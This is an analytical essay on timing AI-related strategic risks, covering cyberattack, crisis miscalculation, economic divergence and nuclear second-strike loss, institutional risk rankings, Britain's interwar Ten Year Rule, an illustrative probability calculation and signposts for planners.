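Near-term risks could do serious harm within two or three years, and decade-scale risks could do so within about ten. If China feared that American AI would expose its nuclear deterrent and did not wait, war could break out years before the United States could find every Chinese submarine. A planner therefore has to estimate when China might fear losing its deterrent separately from when it might lose it.

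### Sorting the risks

Analysts rarely write down how they sort risks by date, but their arguments depend on three tests. The first is whether the risk needs a capability that doesn't exist yet. If it does, it can't come before that capability arrives, which forecasters expect anywhere from 2027 to 2050 or later. The second is whether somebody has to build factories, satellites or weapons first, because that adds years even if the AI is ready. The third is whether leaders could cause the harm just by believing that a capability is coming. If they could, it could happen at any time, whether or not they are right.

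The building test does not always cleanly separate near-term from decade-scale risks. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) describes the most advanced weapons as expensive and slow to manufacture, but it also reports that both sides in Ukraine have devised new drone measures and countermeasures within weeks. An AI-guided drone can therefore be a near-term danger even though it is a physical weapon, and a lead in such drones may last only weeks.

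The belief test is easy to misuse because almost any claim has some believers, so an analyst needs evidence that leaders hold the belief and would act on it. Rendall and colleagues cite such evidence from the United States, where in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find less evidence in China, whose government does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

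| Risk | Needs AI that doesn't exist yet? | Needs years of building? | Can belief alone cause it? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack | No | No | No | Near-term |
| Crisis miscalculation | No | No | Yes | Near-term |
| Economic divergence | Yes | Yes | No | Decade-scale or later |
| Loss of second-strike capability | Probably | Yes | No, but fear of it could start a war | Decade-scale |

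AI can already find flaws in software, and attackers can exploit them without building new factories. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that China and Russia are still positioning themselves inside American networks for future attacks. If the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, the agencies expect Chinese cyberattacks to cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. Nobody has demonstrated the capability needed for a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a whole country's infrastructure. But whoever developed such a weapon could use it almost at once, so cyberattack could go from a minor advantage to a major one faster than any other risk in the table.

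Crisis miscalculation is also possible today, because armed forces have already used AI to choose targets and speed up decisions. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count a rival's planes and missiles but not its AI, so two countries could each think they would win a war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had hacked its systems. AI could also make crises safer by helping to monitor arms agreements or correcting for human emotion. But Rendall and colleagues expect those benefits mainly from AGI, which would mean the dangers come first. They think AI that falls short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively.

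Economic divergence takes much longer, because a country needs AGI first and then the chips and power stations to run it on a huge scale. Even the fast cases in RAND's simulations took about ten more years, which puts most of them after 2036. The time to act may come much sooner, though. RAND found that a follower generally gained more by intervening early than by intervening forcefully later, and warns that waiting for certainty is a choice with a downside. A planner should therefore record both when the harm could occur and the last date when a decision could still help.

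Taking away a rival's second-strike capability also requires years of building, and rivals would add weapons in the meantime. The U.S. Intelligence Community projects that the number of foreign missiles able to strike the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. If rivals fired them all, a defence that stopped 99% would let through about 30 today and about 160 in 2035. The count mixes nuclear and conventional missiles from several countries, so it doesn't show the size of any one country's deterrent, and the agencies give no range or probability for the projection. Still, American defences would have to cut the share of missiles that get through more than fivefold to keep the number from rising.

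Fear of such defences is already affecting policy. According to the same assessment, Chinese officials probably worry that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. So far the main response the agencies describe is diplomatic, with China using arms control talks to focus on the shield's space-based parts. But in a crisis there would be less time to negotiate, and Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire.

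### How institutions divide the horizon

The best-known comparison of the two horizons is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. More than 1,300 experts rated how severe each risk was likely to be over two years and over ten.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of other frontier technologies | 33rd | 25th |
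| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Confrontation through trade and other economic means | 1st | Outside the top ten |
| Armed conflict between or within states | 5th | Outside the top ten |

AI rises further than any other risk, while cyber insecurity falls slightly, which is roughly consistent with the three tests. But the ranking is weak evidence about a strategic advantage. "Adverse outcomes" could refer to job losses as easily as to defeat in a war, and armed conflict drops out of the top ten over the same ten years that AI rises to fifth. The experts also rated severity, not probability. And ranks don't show the size of a change, so if many risks had similar scores, a modest increase could have moved AI up 25 places.

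The wording of the question also matters. When the World Economic Forum asked each expert to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, just ahead of cyber insecurity. It ranked thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten, and time alone can't explain that pattern. A more likely explanation is that the 4% of experts who chose AI were enough to put it eighth when everyone had a single vote, but would have had little effect on an average of everyone's ratings.

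The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* deals mainly with the next year. The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century and expect American leadership to bring a first-mover advantage, but they don't estimate how large or lasting that advantage would be. They also think Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. Most respondents in the Atlantic Council's survey, by contrast, expected China to try to take the island by force within ten years. Both judgements could be right because they cover different periods, but they would lead a government to prepare very differently.

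An official list can also omit a risk for reasons unrelated to when the risk is expected. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the US intelligence assessment omits disinformation, which the World Economic Forum's experts ranked second among risks over a two-year horizon.

For longer horizons, American officials used to have *Global Trends*, a series begun in 1997 that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The Strategic Futures Group, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), produced a new edition about every four years. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, decided to close the group, which she accused of injecting "partisan priorities" into intelligence work. The intelligence agencies lost the office whose main job was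 to look beyond 2036. A critical column, QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, says she also dropped an edition that the staff had already drafted.

The UK Government lists acute and chronic risks separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are emergencies that could happen soon, while its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 medium- and long-term ones. The government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* defines chronic risks as enduring challenges that gradually erode the economy, society or national security, and gives AI as an example.

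That definition fits AI if the technology spreads as electricity did, but not an intelligence explosion or the theft of a powerful model, either of which could change a country's position within months. The government has partly allowed for this. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) described a separate register of AI risks that covers defence and national security and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Applying the tests to each AI risk would be simpler than giving the whole technology one label.

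### Britain's Ten Year Rule

A planning horizon can itself do harm if it moves forward every year. In August 1919 the British War Cabinet told the armed forces to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, needed to save money. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* recounts that he told Parliament armaments were the only place for large savings, because he had to pay for debt and pensions and could not cut education. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the Cabinet to restart the ten years every day until it chose to cancel the rule.

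Suppose the navy needed eight years to prepare for a great war. If ministers in 1919 had expected a war in 1929, the navy would have had to start by 1921. Under the rolling rule, ministers always assumed war was ten years away, so the navy never had to start. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, warned that it was dangerous to be "nine and a half years away from preparedness".

The rule's forecast that Britain would have ten years without a great war was correct whenever it was made before September 1929. It was wrong only for the last two and a half years before the Cabinet dropped it in March 1932. Even then, ministers said that the economic crisis ruled out a large increase in spending. Gibbs's official history, *Grand Strategy*, dates the first programme to repair the armed forces' deficiencies to 1933 and 1934. Correcting the forecast did not lead to quick preparation, because the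 shortage of money that had made the old forecast attractive remained.

Historians disagree about how much damage the rule did. Older accounts held that the Treasury used it to control the armed forces throughout the period. Ferris (1987), in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924*, argues that it had little effect on the forces' policies before 1924. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, accepts that it helped the Treasury limit spending from about 1925, but finds that its effect in the 1920s was smaller than historians have generally thought.

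The spending figures mostly support Ferris and Bell. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22 and £102 million in 1932. About 87% of that fall came in the first two years, when Britain was demobilising after the First World War and would have cut spending anyway. According to Prospect's *Myths of appeasement*, spending adjusted for the rising value of the pound was roughly level from 1924 to 1934 and close to its 1905–10 level.

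However, level spending doesn't prove the forces were ready. In 1931 the head of the navy, Frederick Field, reported that the navy could no longer protect British trade adequately in a war. Admirals have an interest in reporting weakness, but Britain also faced a stronger Japan than it had in 1910. The rule probably did less to cause the cuts than to help the Treasury refuse new projects that would take years to finish.

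A writer in The Political Quarterly sees a version of the rule in Britain's 2010 defence review, which reorganised the armed forces for conflicts after 2020. A government could make the same mistake with AI by assuming each year that its nuclear deterrent is safe for another ten. To avoid this, it can choose a calendar date and count backwards. If the deterrent has to withstand better sensors by 2036 and new submarines take eight years to build, ministers must decide whether to build them by 2028, whatever next year's forecast is.

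### An illustrative calculation

A planner can make one estimate that combines when AGI might arrive, how long it would take to turn into a strategic advantage, and whether the leader would keep its lead. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from a forecast. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance of arriving in 2032, and a 30% chance of arriving after 2036 or never. Suppose also that turning it into a strategic advantage takes either three or nine years, with equal probability, and that the leader has a 20% chance of keeping its lead for long enough.

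| AGI arrives | Probability | Advantage if conversion takes 3 years | Advantage if conversion takes 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 2031 | 2037 |
| 2032 | 30% | 2035 | 2041 |
| After 2036 or never | 30% | Too late | Too late |

Only the two cases with three-year conversion fall within the period, so the probability of an advantage by 2036 is

(0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) × 0.20 = 0.07, or 7%.

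None of that probability falls before 2031, so on these numbers a strategic advantage isn't a near-term risk, even though AGI may be only two years away.

If the planner became certain that AGI would arrive in 2028, her estimate would rise only to 10%, because conversion would still take too long half the time. If she instead put the chance that the lead survives at 50% rather than 20%, her estimate would rise to 17.5%. News about rivals' ability to catch up should therefore change her estimate more than news about arrival dates, although arrival dates get most of the attention.

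The estimate also depends on the cut-off. If the slower conversion took eight years instead of nine, a 2028 arrival could lead to an advantage in 2036 rather than 2037, and the estimate would rise to 11%. That is a larger increase than certainty about arrival would give her.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that arrival, conversion and the survival of the lead are independent, so learning that one had happened would not change the probability of the others. A fast intelligence explosion would break that assumption, because an AI that arrived early might also design weapons quickly and put the leader too far ahead for its rival to catch up.

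Suppose such an explosion happens in half of the cases where AGI arrives in 2028, or 20% of all cases. Conversion then always takes three years, and the lead survives 60% of the time. To keep the overall figures as they were, the remaining cases must have a 37.5% chance of three-year conversion and a 10% chance that the lead survives. AGI arrives by 2032 without an explosion in 50% of all cases, so the probability of an advantage by 2036 becomes

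0.20 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.375 × 0.10 = 0.139, or about 14%.

Each of the original figures is still correct on average, but the answer has doubled. It could also fall to about 5% if an explosion always alarmed the rival into stealing the model or sabotaging the project. The lead would then never survive an explosion, and it would have to survive 25% of the time in the other cases to keep the average at 20%. A forecaster who publishes separate probabilities for arrival, conversion and survival therefore also has to say how they would change together, or readers can't combine them.

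### Signposts

A planner can decide in advance which events should change her estimate, and which part of it they should change. Most public attention goes to capability milestones, such as an AI that automates research. RAND advises governments to also watch the strength of economic feedback, especially for signs that leads have stopped fading and begun to grow. It suggests measuring how fast a country deploys AI, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much wider use improves its models.

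One of RAND's examples shows why watching for milestones isn't enough. The lead grows even though the AI is about as productive as a person and followers close nearly a fifth of any gap each year. This happens because the loop between deployment and technology has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the forces that close the gap. Someone who watched only for superintelligence would see nothing alarming. Such cases were very rare in the simulations because a shortage of hardware usually interrupts the loop, so analysts have good reason to watch spending on chips and data centres too.

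Analysts can best judge whether a lead will survive by repeatedly using the same private tests to measure how many months Chinese labs trail American ones. If the lag grew over several releases while American labs were speeding up, that would suggest the American labs were keeping the benefit to themselves. If Chinese labs sped up at about the same time, or stole a leading model, the planner should lower her estimate even if AGI looked closer than before. In the illustrative calculation, a theft that reduced the lead's chance of survival from 20% to 5% would reduce the final probability from 7% to under 2%.

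Turning advanced AI into military power leaves physical traces that rivals would notice, such as thousands of interceptors in orbit and the factories that build them. If AGI has arrived by 2030 but nobody has begun to deploy such systems, forecasters should sharply lower their estimate of the chance that a great power will lose its second-strike capability by 2036. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects competitors to look for ways to defeat large satellite networks during the coming decade, and a successful test of a weapon that can do so would be a reason to lower the estimate further.

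To judge the danger of war by miscalculation, analysts can watch for changes in how states control their nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that several countries have given assurances that people will stay in charge of launch decisions. But they doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge, because the Soviet Union built a partly automated system known as "dead hand" and weaker states that are losing ground might want something similar. If a country withdrew its assurance, or moved its missiles to launch on warning, the near-term risk would rise even without any advance in AI.

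Some signposts may become visible too late for governments to respond. Segal points out that the leading labs hold most of the knowledge about new models, so a breakthrough could take governments by surprise. RAND warns that governments may have to respond faster than a normal policy cycle allows, and recommends that they prepare options in advance. For example, a defence ministry could design and test decoys for its missile launchers now, and agree to order them in quantity once a rival starts to launch satellites that could track the launchers.
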